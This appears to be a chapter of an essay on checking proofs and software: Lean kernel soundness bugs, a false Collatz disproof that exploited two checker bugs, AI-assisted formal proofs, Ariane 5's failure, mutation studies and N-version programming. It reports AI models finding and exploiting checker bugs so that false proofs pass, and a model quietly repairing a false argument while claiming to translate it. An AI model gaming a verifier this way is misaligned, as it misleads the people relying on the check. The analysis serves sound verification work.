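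Other programmers have written their own versions of the kernel. Lean's slides of June 2026 list Nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Anyone can submit a new checker to a public test site. If two checkers disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug.

### Why nobody needs to sample a formal proof

The test site records how long each checker takes. The times below, from Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, are for kiota, an independent kernel written in Rust.

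| Library | Time to check everything |
|---|---|
| Lean's basic definitions | 63 seconds |
| Lean's standard library | 2 minutes |
| Cslib, a computer science library | 10 minutes |
| Mathlib, the main mathematics library | 37 minutes |

Checking a random 95% of Mathlib instead of all of it would save kiota about two minutes, which is too little to justify a 5% chance of missing a single bad step.

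Computers can check even enormous proofs quickly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without stopping would take a person 201 days. The checker Nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds, and another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

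These times do not include producing the formal proof, which can take a great deal of work. In September 2026, about ten thousand AI agents at OpenAI spent 88 hours on a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Writing that proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). But once a formal proof exists, anyone with a computer can check all of it again.

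### A disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A disproof has to show that some starting number never reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and Nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that is never true, and reported the problem to Lean's developers. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have "proved" that the conjecture is true, or that 1 equals 2.

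Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had gone wrong in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs:

- **Lean's kernel** lost part of an unusual kind of definition before checking it. Whatever an author put in that part went unexamined.
- **Nanoda** did examine that part, but in one kind of expression it failed to check a name.

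The disproof put an expression that Nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that Lean's kernel did not check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, but the copy of Nanoda that accepted the disproof predated the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug.

An author using Lean in the ordinary way could not have triggered the kernel bug by accident. Lean normally checks a definition before passing it to the kernel, and that check catches the bad part. The disproof bypassed the check by using a small program to send its definition straight to the kernel.

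The developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. In Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, they urged anyone who might receive a dishonest proof to update Nanoda as well, and promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. De Moura expected more cases like this one. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," he wrote, in a comment that Openwall (2026) reproduces. (A *soundness bug* is one that lets a checker accept a false statement.)

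### The bugs that followed

Proof assistants other than Lean have had such bugs too. A search of Rocq's kernel had found seven in March 2026. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz case, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

In Lean, AI models helped find several of them. Six days before Gopinathan's report, the developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, that bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. The release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve changes to make the kernel safer. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz disproof. Two of the five bugs could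 also have fooled someone using comparator without an independent checker.

The next update, on 21 August 2026, fixed two more bugs that show how far independent checkers can help. One let through a false proof that Nanoda also accepted. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the other using the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs based on it, and Nanoda rejected both. The table compares these two bugs, taken from Lean's release notes of the same date, with the Collatz disproof.

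| False proof | Lean's kernel | Nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collatz disproof, July | Accepted | Old version accepted, bug since fixed | Has the same bug as the kernel |
| First August bug | Accepted | Accepted | Probably does not have the bug |
| Second August bug | Accepted | Rejected | Not reported |

Lean4lean did not catch the false Collatz disproof because its author had copied the relevant part of its design from Lean's kernel. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another, because programmers have written the versions in different languages. The first August bug shows that using different languages is not always enough. But if the developers are right about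 lean4lean, running current versions of all three checkers would have produced at least one rejection in every row of the table.

Lean can also accept a false proof when its kernel has no bug. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a false proof that Lean marked as correct. The fault was in a routine for cutting up text. Lean lets an author skip a long calculation by running compiled code and trusting the answer, so anyone who accepts such a proof trusts much more than the small kernel. The shortcut is easy to detect because Lean lists it among the proof's assumptions.

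### From the proof to the kernel

When a proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof, a single wrong step does no harm because the kernel, the program that checks each step, will reject it. But a single bug in the kernel can let through a proof of any statement, even a false one.

This is still a big improvement. A referee who finds a mistake in a paper helps the readers of that paper and of any work built on it. Fixing a bug in the kernel improves the check on every Lean proof, including old ones, which anyone can recheck. The kernel is also small enough for people to study closely, and attackers can try to break it as often as they like. Once a bug they report is fixed, later authors can't exploit it. The test site includes 97 deliberately bad proofs and definitions, most of them tiny. Kiota rejected 95 of them and gave no verdict on the other two.

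Nobody knows how many bugs remain. The fixes of July and August 2026 show that AI models can find mistakes that people had missed. A few months without new bug discoveries would be better evidence that the bugs are running out than another long list of fixes.

A second checker helps because a false proof then has to get past both. Suppose each checker would wrongly accept one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the bad proofs arise by accident, only one in a million would get past both. But that estimate is of little use when someone is looking for a proof that passes, because a person or an AI model can search for a bug in each checker and combine them. The Collatz disproof was made this way. Against such a search, the number of separate bugs an attacker has to find matters more than how rare they are. The Collatz disproof needed two, while the first August bug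 was apparently enough on its own.

AI-written proofs may be closer to the second situation even when nobody intends to cheat. A model that keeps trying until Lean accepts its work can succeed by finding either a valid proof or a bug that makes Lean accept an invalid one. An honest mistake in a proof, by contrast, is very unlikely to trigger such a bug.

When the Lean and Mathlib communities checked Alpöge's proof in November, they ran Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers on an exported copy of it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The copy contained no executable code, so it could not interfere with the checkers. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Those proofs also need checking, and the computer still has to run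 the checkers correctly, but a forgotten case of the kind behind the Collatz disproof should be much less likely.

The communities declared full confidence in the result on 21 November, one day after its release. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some checks were still running the next day, including a second run of the whole exported proof through Lean's own kernel. The finished checks had found no errors.

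### Is it the right statement?

As with the proofs rewritten for spot checks, somebody still has to read the *specification*, the precise statement of what the proof should prove or the program should do.

A checker can accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture without having a bug. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0. Zero is even, and half of 0 is 0, so a sequence that starts there never reaches 1. If an author states the conjecture for all natural numbers and forgets to exclude 0, anyone can disprove that statement in a few lines, and every checker will correctly accept the disproof. But the disproof doesn't apply to the actual conjecture, which covers only positive integers.

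The usual protection is to settle on the statement before anyone offers a proof. Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, so Alpöge did not have to write his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a peer-reviewed article, had described it sixteen months before he released his proof. Two separate tools confirmed that his main theorems matched the intended statements. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion, members of the Lean community recommend settling the statements of other open problems in advance too, in files that contain the statement and import only Mathlib. Authors then have a clear target that they cannot quietly change.

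Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who expected errors in OpenAI's October manuscripts, also checked Alpöge's proof for hidden assumptions. He found only the three basic axioms that Lean proofs normally use, according to HeadTopics. He also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This is a good way to catch a misstated theorem, because a version that is too weak usually won't imply those statements.

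A reader who only wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true now has to check one short statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. People have to check those definitions in full, because a single error in them can still ruin the result. But the definitions are part of a shared library, so other mathematicians have already used them and proved things about them, and a wrong definition would probably have caused trouble elsewhere.

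### When the Lean proof and the paper are different proofs

OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes result as a 166-page paper and as a Lean version, which caused some confusion about how the two were related. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that a second AI model wrote the Lean version. The theorem is that a fluid obeying the equations can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, if a smooth outside force drives it. It does not cover a fluid with no outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier-Stokes problem.

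Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions and found that the Lean proof does not follow the paper. They describe differences in the intermediate results and the arguments for them, but not in the main theorem.

One example is a lemma about how smooth a function has to be. To control the first m derivatives of a certain output, the paper's version requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean version requires m + 5, so it is weaker. Another example is an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method.

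A small experiment in the same study shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues took the true statement that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and gave ChatGPT a false proof of it, which factored the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That cannot be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked ChatGPT to write the false proof in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

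So the written proof was wrong although its "translation" was right, and a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have trusted both. The model had to produce something Lean would accept, and the easiest way to do that was to repair the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. If so, the theorem has one proof that a machine has fully checked and perhaps a second that people still have to read.

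The mismatch matters more to mathematicians who want to use the paper. If their own theorem depends on the lemma with m + 4 derivatives, the Lean proof does not support it, because it proves only the weaker result with m + 5. They would have to check the printed proof themselves or find out whether m + 5 is enough. Two of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October failed because they borrowed a construction in this way. A Lean proof would have protected them only if it had included that construction.

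Bastounis and colleagues therefore want papers like this to go through ordinary peer review, even when they come with a Lean proof. They also argue that no program can reliably translate every mathematical text without changing its meaning. Resolving the ambiguities in such texts is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve for every input. This result is about all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular lemma with its Lean version. Once the researchers had told ChatGPT where to look, it took just over three minutes to describe each of the two mismatches, with page and line numbers, but confirming them by hand took much longer.

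An author could make that comparison easier by stating each important lemma in Lean exactly as it appears in the paper and linking the two. Readers would then have to compare only the statements, since the kernel would check the proofs. If a model wrote a new paper from the Lean proof, somebody would still have to check that the paper matched the code.

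## One fault in a flight program: Ariane 5, and how often a single fault matters

Unlike a wrong step in a proof, a wrong line in a program does harm only when the program runs on certain inputs, so it can stay for years in software that works. The European rocket Ariane 4 flew with such a line in its guidance software without trouble. Its successor, Ariane 5, reused the software. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began.

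The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, appointed an independent board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions to investigate the loss. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces it to one number that was too large for the space the program reserved for it.

### From one number to the loss of the rocket

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and motion. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup with identical hardware and software. A separate main computer used the active unit's readings to steer the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles.

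Before launch, each unit aligned itself by working out which way was down and which way was north. During alignment, the program calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the sideways speed the unit sensed. It stored this value as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large numbers, and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Alignment served no purpose after liftoff, but the program continued it for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

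The Inquiry Board reconstructed what happened next, with times counted from the ignition of the main engine:

1. At 36.7 seconds, about 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias in the backup unit grew too large to convert. The conversion raised an error and the unit shut down.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped.
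3. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, and the main computer treated it as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. At about 39 seconds the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

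### Why nobody had protected the conversion

Engineers had analysed every operation that could raise this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because protection takes computing time and they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or far below the danger level.

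They were right about the horizontal bias for Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 accelerates harder at first and follows a different path, so its horizontal speed builds up five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anybody had used trajectory data to check the three unprotected variables.

The alignment routine was still running because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Keeping it running allowed the launch team to resume a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

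The specification also required each unit to shut down its processor after any error of this type. That rule suits random hardware faults, because a healthy unit can take over from the broken one. But this fault was in software that both units ran, so the rule shut down both, even though their hardware was working. This was a common-mode failure, like the one that lean4lean shared with Lean's kernel. A backup with separately written software might have kept running.

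### What a random sample would have caught

A reader who checked a random 5% of the unit's code would have had only a 5% chance of reaching the unprotected conversion, and might not have recognized it as wrong. The engineers had already examined that line and judged it safe. Rereading the code could not have corrected them, because the mistake was in their assumptions about the flight. The source code did not even include the reason three variables had no protection. Checking every line is hardly better than checking a few if the checker has almost no chance of noticing the error.

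A sample of inputs would have done much better, provided it came from Ariane 5. An input to this program is a whole flight, with all the motions that the sensors pick up. Any number of Ariane 4 flights would have gone well, but according to the Inquiry Board, a single simulated Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem, and engineers could have run one on the ground by feeding artificial signals to the unit. The project did simulate many complete flights, but with software models in place of the two real units. Engineers had originally planned to include the real units but changed their minds in 1992. After the accident, a simulation that combined the unit's software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

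A *fault* is a defect in a program, and a *failure* is wrong behaviour when the program runs. The *failure region* of a fault is the set of inputs on which it causes a failure. In *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) examined these regions in a set of experimental programs. They observe that faults often cause failure only under special conditions.

A programmer might write a calendar that treats every fourth year as a leap year, forgetting that 1900 and 2100 are not leap years, although 2000 is. The calendar is still right for every year from 1901 to 2099, and it is wrong for three years in the full 400-year cycle. The faulty line is always in the program, but users see a failure only if they ask about one of those years.

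So a program's fragility has two measures. Its margin over lines is the smallest number of wrong lines that can make it fail, which is one for the calendar. Its *exposure* over inputs is the share of uses that fall in a failure region. If that share is p, n random tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^n. By the Rule of Three, a 95% chance of seeing a failure takes about 3/p tests.

| Fault | Uses | Share that fail | Random tests needed |
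|---|---|---|---|
| Missing century rule | Years 1901 to 2099 | None | No number is enough |
| Missing century rule | Whole 400-year cycle | 0.75% | About 400 |
| Pentium division table | Random divisions | 1 in 9 billion | About 27 billion |
| Unprotected conversion | Ariane 4 flights | None | No number is enough |
| Unprotected conversion | Ariane 5 flights | Probably nearly all | One |

Testing a sample of inputs can therefore work where reading a sample of lines fails, even when one fault can ruin the program. But the tests have to resemble the program's future use. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can show that software on which lives depend fails rarely enough, because the tolerable failure rate is so low.

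A backup that runs the same program on slightly different inputs can help if the failure region is small, because one of the inputs may fall outside it. Ariane's two units had separate sensors, so their readings would have differed a little, but both units failed because the horizontal bias was too large in each.

### Cut sets and the size of the margin

Safety engineers have their own way of working out how many things must go wrong. They draw a *fault tree*, with the accident at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate means that any one of the causes beneath it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. Here is a much simplified tree for Ariane's guidance:

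```
                    guidance lost
                          |
                          OR
                  /               \
                AND            fault in the software
              /     \           that both units run
      hardware      hardware
      fault in      fault in
       unit 1        unit 2
```

A *minimal cut set* is a group of faults that together cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were missing. This tree's two minimal cut sets are the pair of hardware faults and the software fault alone. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains.

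The margin is the size of the smallest minimal cut set, which here is one. Adding a third identical unit would enlarge the first set to three hardware faults, but the margin would still be one because all three units would share the software fault. Suppose that each unit breaks down independently on one flight in 1,000 and that the shared software fault occurs on one in 10,000. Two units would both break down on one flight in a million, so the software fault would be 100 times as likely to end the mission.

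Larger systems usually have cut sets of several sizes. For a drone without backup equipment, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Qualitative analysis* lists the flight control software, the engine and the inertial unit among the parts that can each bring it down alone. A failed radio brings it down only if the battery is also low. If every step of a proof is essential, its fault tree would be a single OR gate over errors in all the steps, and an error in any one step would be a cut set by itself.

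Ariane's margin was one, even though the accident also depended on other conditions. The alignment routine had to be running after lift-off, the rocket had to gain horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4 did, and the unit had to shut down instead of carrying on. These conditions were features of every Ariane 5 flight, so they offered no protection, and one unprotected conversion was enough to cause the accident. The Inquiry Board remarks that the conversion error alone did not doom the mission, and calls the decision to stop the processor fatal.

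The engineers could therefore also have raised the margin without finding the fault. The Board recommended switching off alignment immediately after lift-off, so that the conversion would never run in flight. It also recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. With either change, the unprotected line would probably have been harmless.

### Random changes that leave a program working

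The Ariane 5 accident is famous because it was spectacular, but one accident cannot show how often a single fault matters. Several groups of researchers have measured this by deliberately adding faults to programs, and found that programs tolerate them much better than the accident suggests.

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, including 14 pieces of production software. Each change copied, deleted or swapped either statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled code. They changed only code that the program's tests ran, since a change anywhere else would pass automatically. They made at least 200 altered copies with each kind of change and counted how many still passed every test.

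On average 36.8% did. The lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Schulte and colleagues call this share *mutational robustness*.

Some of the tests were poor, but four of the programs were short sorting routines whose tests covered every statement and instruction, and their average was still 26.7%. The researchers examined 35 of the surviving versions of one routine, bubble sort, by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that did not matter, six did some unnecessary work, and the others had similarly harmless differences. In another experiment, they made 250 harmless changes, one after another, to a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions, and it still passed its tests.

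Many programs have lines that can be wrong, or at least different, without harm. There is often more than one correct way to do a job. Quicksort, for example, splits a list in two and can sort either half first.

### Passing the tests and being correct

In the same study, the result depended heavily on the tests. When the researchers replaced the bubble sort tests with one that checked only whether the program compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of the altered copies passed, compared with about 26% under the original tests. Roughly two thirds of the programs that passed the weak test therefore did not sort properly.

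Even a good set of tests covers only some of a program's possible inputs. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and held back one extra test for each bug. They then generated 5,000 randomly altered copies of each program, all of which passed its existing tests. In eight of the 11 programs, at least one copy also passed a held-back test, because the random change had repaired or avoided a planted bug. Both the copy and the buggy program passed the existing tests, but the buggy program failed the held-back one. Baudry, Allier and colleagues (2015) developed a way to find such differences automatically by extending a program's tests to new inputs.

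Ariane's guidance software had something better than a set of tests behind it, namely years of successful flights. They were all Ariane 4 flights.

### Disturbing a program while it runs

To avoid weak tests, Danglot, Preux and colleagues chose ten Java programs whose output they could check completely (*Correctness Attraction*, 2016). For instance, they could compare a sorted list with the right answer, or decrypt an encrypted message and compare the result with the original. The programs were 42 to 568 lines long, and each ran on 20 inputs.

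The researchers changed one value during each run of a program, without altering its code. They either added 1 to a whole number or flipped a true-or-false value, and the runs covered every possible place and moment for the change. The result was still correct in 67.76% of these 2,917,701 runs. Averaged over the ten programs, the share was 66% for whole numbers and 37% for true-or-false values, which often decide what the program does next.

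Results for individual programs varied widely around the averages. Adding 1 somewhere left the result correct in 94% of runs of a program that finds edges in images, but in only 29% for MD5, which condenses a text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is supposed to change when anything in the text changes, so an error in computing it usually changes it too.

Within a single program the contrast can be total. The version of quicksort that Danglot and colleagues tested has 41 places where the program uses a whole number:

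- **At 19 of them**, adding 1 never spoiled the result. One of these picks the element that divides the list in two, and its neighbour does the job just as well.
- **At three of them**, adding 1 always spoiled the result.
- **At the other 19**, it depended on the input and the moment.

Quicksort survived 77% of the disturbances overall, but none of those at three particular places. The 77% fairly describes its average behaviour, but doesn't justify leaving those three places unchecked.

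These disturbances were also milder than an ordinary fault, such as a wrong line of code, which is wrong every time the program reaches it. Each disturbance lasted for only one moment of one run, like a brief hardware glitch.

### Servers that carry on after an error

In *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*, Rinard, Cadar and colleagues went further and made programs ignore certain errors. They worked on a common fault in C programs, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The excess may overwrite something else in memory and crash the program, or let an attacker take it over.

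In *failure-oblivious computing*, the compiler adds a check to every use of memory so that the program keeps running after an invalid read or write. The added code discards any data the program tries to write outside a block, and supplies a made-up value when the program tries to read outside one.

Rinard and colleagues tried this on five widely used programs with known faults: the web server Apache, the mail server Sendmail, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and the file manager Midnight Commander. They compiled each program in three ways: with no checks, with checks that stopped the program at the first error, and with checks that let it carry on.

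In Pine, an email with an unusual sender's name made the first two versions stop before the user could read any mail. The third version cut the name short in the list of messages, where nobody could see the difference, and showed it in full when the user opened the message. Sendmail made a memory error every time it checked for work, so the version that stopped at errors was unusable. The version that continued past them correctly delivered all of the hundreds of thousands of messages it received over several days. The group also ran its own website on the third version of Apache for nine months, at about 400 outside requests a day, and noticed no problems.

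The method works for these programs because they handle one request at a time, and an error in one request rarely affects the next. Rinard and colleagues expect it to be less suitable for many numerical programs, where one wrong value can spread through the whole calculation.

Whether a program can safely continue with a wrong value depends on what the value is for, and both situations arose on Ariane 5. The horizontal bias was useless after lift-off, so a made-up value would probably have done no harm, and stopping the unit was the wrong response. The main computer did continue with meaningless data when it read a diagnostic pattern as the rocket's position, and it swung the nozzles in response.

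### How much checking tolerance saves

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that any wrong line ruins a program. They do not help a sampler nearly as much as one might expect. Suppose that a program has exactly one wrong line and that 37% of wrong lines are harmless, about the average that Schulte and colleagues found. A checker reads a random sample of the lines and recognizes any error in it. A harmful error gets through if the line is harmful and the sample misses it, so the probability is

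0.63 × (share of lines left unread).

To bring this down to 5%, the checker has to read 92% of the lines instead of 95%. If two thirds of wrong lines were harmless, reading 85% would be enough.

Even these modest savings are overstated, because they count harmless errors in the sample's favor. A risk limit applies to the cases in which the program is broken. In those cases, a checker who reads 92% of the lines misses the error 8% of the time, and one who reads 85% misses it 15% of the time. To meet a 5% risk limit, the checker still has to read 95% of the lines.

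The errors left in finished software are also not random. Programmers test a program before releasing it and fix the faults they find, so the faults that remain are the ones the tests missed. Deleting a random statement usually causes an obvious failure, but the Ariane conversion caused none in all the years it flew on Ariane 4.

Tolerance would save a lot of work if the checker knew which lines were critical. In quicksort, the checker could start with the three places where a disturbance always spoiled the result and leave the 19 harmless ones until last. The Inquiry Board recommended something similar for Ariane, asking engineers to identify critical software in great detail and look for single points of failure. Such a list depends on the assumptions of the people who write it. Ariane's engineers had narrowed the danger to seven variables, including the one that caused the failure, but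 they judged that one safe, apparently without checking it against any flight path.

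## Several versions of one program: the Knight-Leveson experiment and AI-written versions

Engineers who cannot tell which lines of a program are critical can have the whole program written several times and compare the results. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, separate teams write programs to the same specification. The programs run on the same input, and a majority vote decides the output. Separately written programs should have different faults, unlike Ariane 5's backup unit, which ran the same software as the active unit and so had the same fault.

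By the mid-1980s some engineers already relied on this idea. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected if the programs' results kept differing. Swedish State Railways also used two programs for signalling, and the lights turned red if the results differed.

### What a vote among three versions promises

Suppose that each of three versions fails on a share p of all inputs, and that the failures are independent. The vote fails when at least two versions fail on the same input, which has a probability of

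3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For small p this is about 3p². If each version fails on one input in 1,000, the vote fails on about three in a million, so a single version fails more than 300 times as often as the vote. The margin rises from one version to two.

A few shared failures remove most of this gain. If 1% of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail, those inputs add ten failures per million, and the vote's total rises from three to about 13. If 10% are shared, the total is about 102, so the vote is only ten times as reliable as one version. Better programmers would not change that ratio much. If every version became ten times as reliable but a tenth of the failures were still shared, the vote would fail on about ten inputs per million and a single version on 100.

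### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checked 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size.

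Each student received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of 200 for every program, because using the same set might have filtered out faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, already tested several million times. A program produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

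Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and even the worst program was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, three or more would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million inputs.

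In a later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they report that groups of three versions using voting failed on about 40 inputs per million on average, compared with 700 for a single version. Voting therefore made the programs about 17 times as reliable. The formula 3p² predicts about 1.5 failures per million, an improvement of nearly 500 times.

### What the shared faults had in common

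Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The faults unique to one program included ordinary slips, such as typing the wrong variable name. The shared ones were harder to see and came from misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic.

In four versions, the programmer compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but a program with limited precision can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. For example, the cosine of 0° is 1 and the cosine of half a degree is about 0.99996. More than one programmer also made a mistake when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. They measured the angle at one of the points but forgot that the points are in line if the angle is either 0° or 180°, and checked for only one of these values.

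Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake made the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times each, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programs with seemingly unrelated faults in different places also often failed on the same inputs.

Separating the programmers between two universities did not help much either, since all the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared at both. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also wrote a version with several shared faults. This may be because compilers and tests catch most random slips, so the faults that survive come mainly from misconceptions that many people have.

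### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Let θ(x) (theta) be the share of all programmers whose version would fail on a particular input x. If θ(x) is 10%, two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with a probability of 1%. Averaging over all inputs gives

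chance that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ,

where p is the average of θ, and the variance measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally hard. If some inputs are harder than others, versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

The table applies this to three cases in which a single version always fails on 1,000 inputs per million.

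| Which inputs cause trouble | Share of versions that fail on them | Failures per million with three versions |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs equally | 0.1% | 3 |
| One input in 100 | 10% | 280 |
| One input in 600 | 60% | 1,080 |

In the last row, voting makes the system worse because most programmers get the hard inputs wrong and outvote those who get them right. Adding more versions would make a wrong majority more likely on those inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model therefore shows that predicting the reliability of the vote requires knowing how unevenly the difficulty is spread, as well as the average reliability of the versions.

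### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) objected to Knight and Leveson's conclusion. They said Knight and Leveson's student programmers had worked without a rigorous development process, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In a UCLA study with six versions, the researchers had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

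Knight and Leveson replied that the success of a vote depends on whether the programs fail on the same inputs, not on whether their faults are identical. They also said they could find no test of independence in the published UCLA results. They had deliberately kept their own specification short so that the programmers could choose the algorithm. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and included so much of the design that they considered the programs' designs practically identical.

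They also pointed to an experiment led by Eckhardt at NASA, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Students at four universities wrote 20 versions, and again the versions did not fail independently. A single version failed on 0.6% of inputs, and a vote among three failed on 0.02%. The simple formula gives about 0.01%, so the gap was much smaller than in the 1986 experiment. Shared failures evidently do much more harm in some tasks than in others.

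The objection that the programmers were students has lasted longer. *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Jones, 2026) compares it to the criticism that psychologists draw too many conclusions from American undergraduates. According to Shape of Code, programmers in later experiments had much lower error rates. Knight and Leveson accept that professionals might produce different results, but suspect that student programs would contain more random errors, not more shared ones.

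Knight and Leveson also disagreed with their critics about what counts as a failure. Mark Joseph, one of them, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make the *same* mistake. If all three versions give different answers, the system gives none. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. They are right about a rocket in flight. But for someone testing a program before release, a disagreement between versions is useful because it identifies an input to investigate. The danger then is that two programs give the same wrong answer.

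### Running the experiment again with AI

Cost was always a major obstacle to N-version programming, since writing three versions costs about three times as much as writing one. AI models have made extra versions cheap, but the question is whether the mistakes in these versions are any less alike than those in versions written by people.

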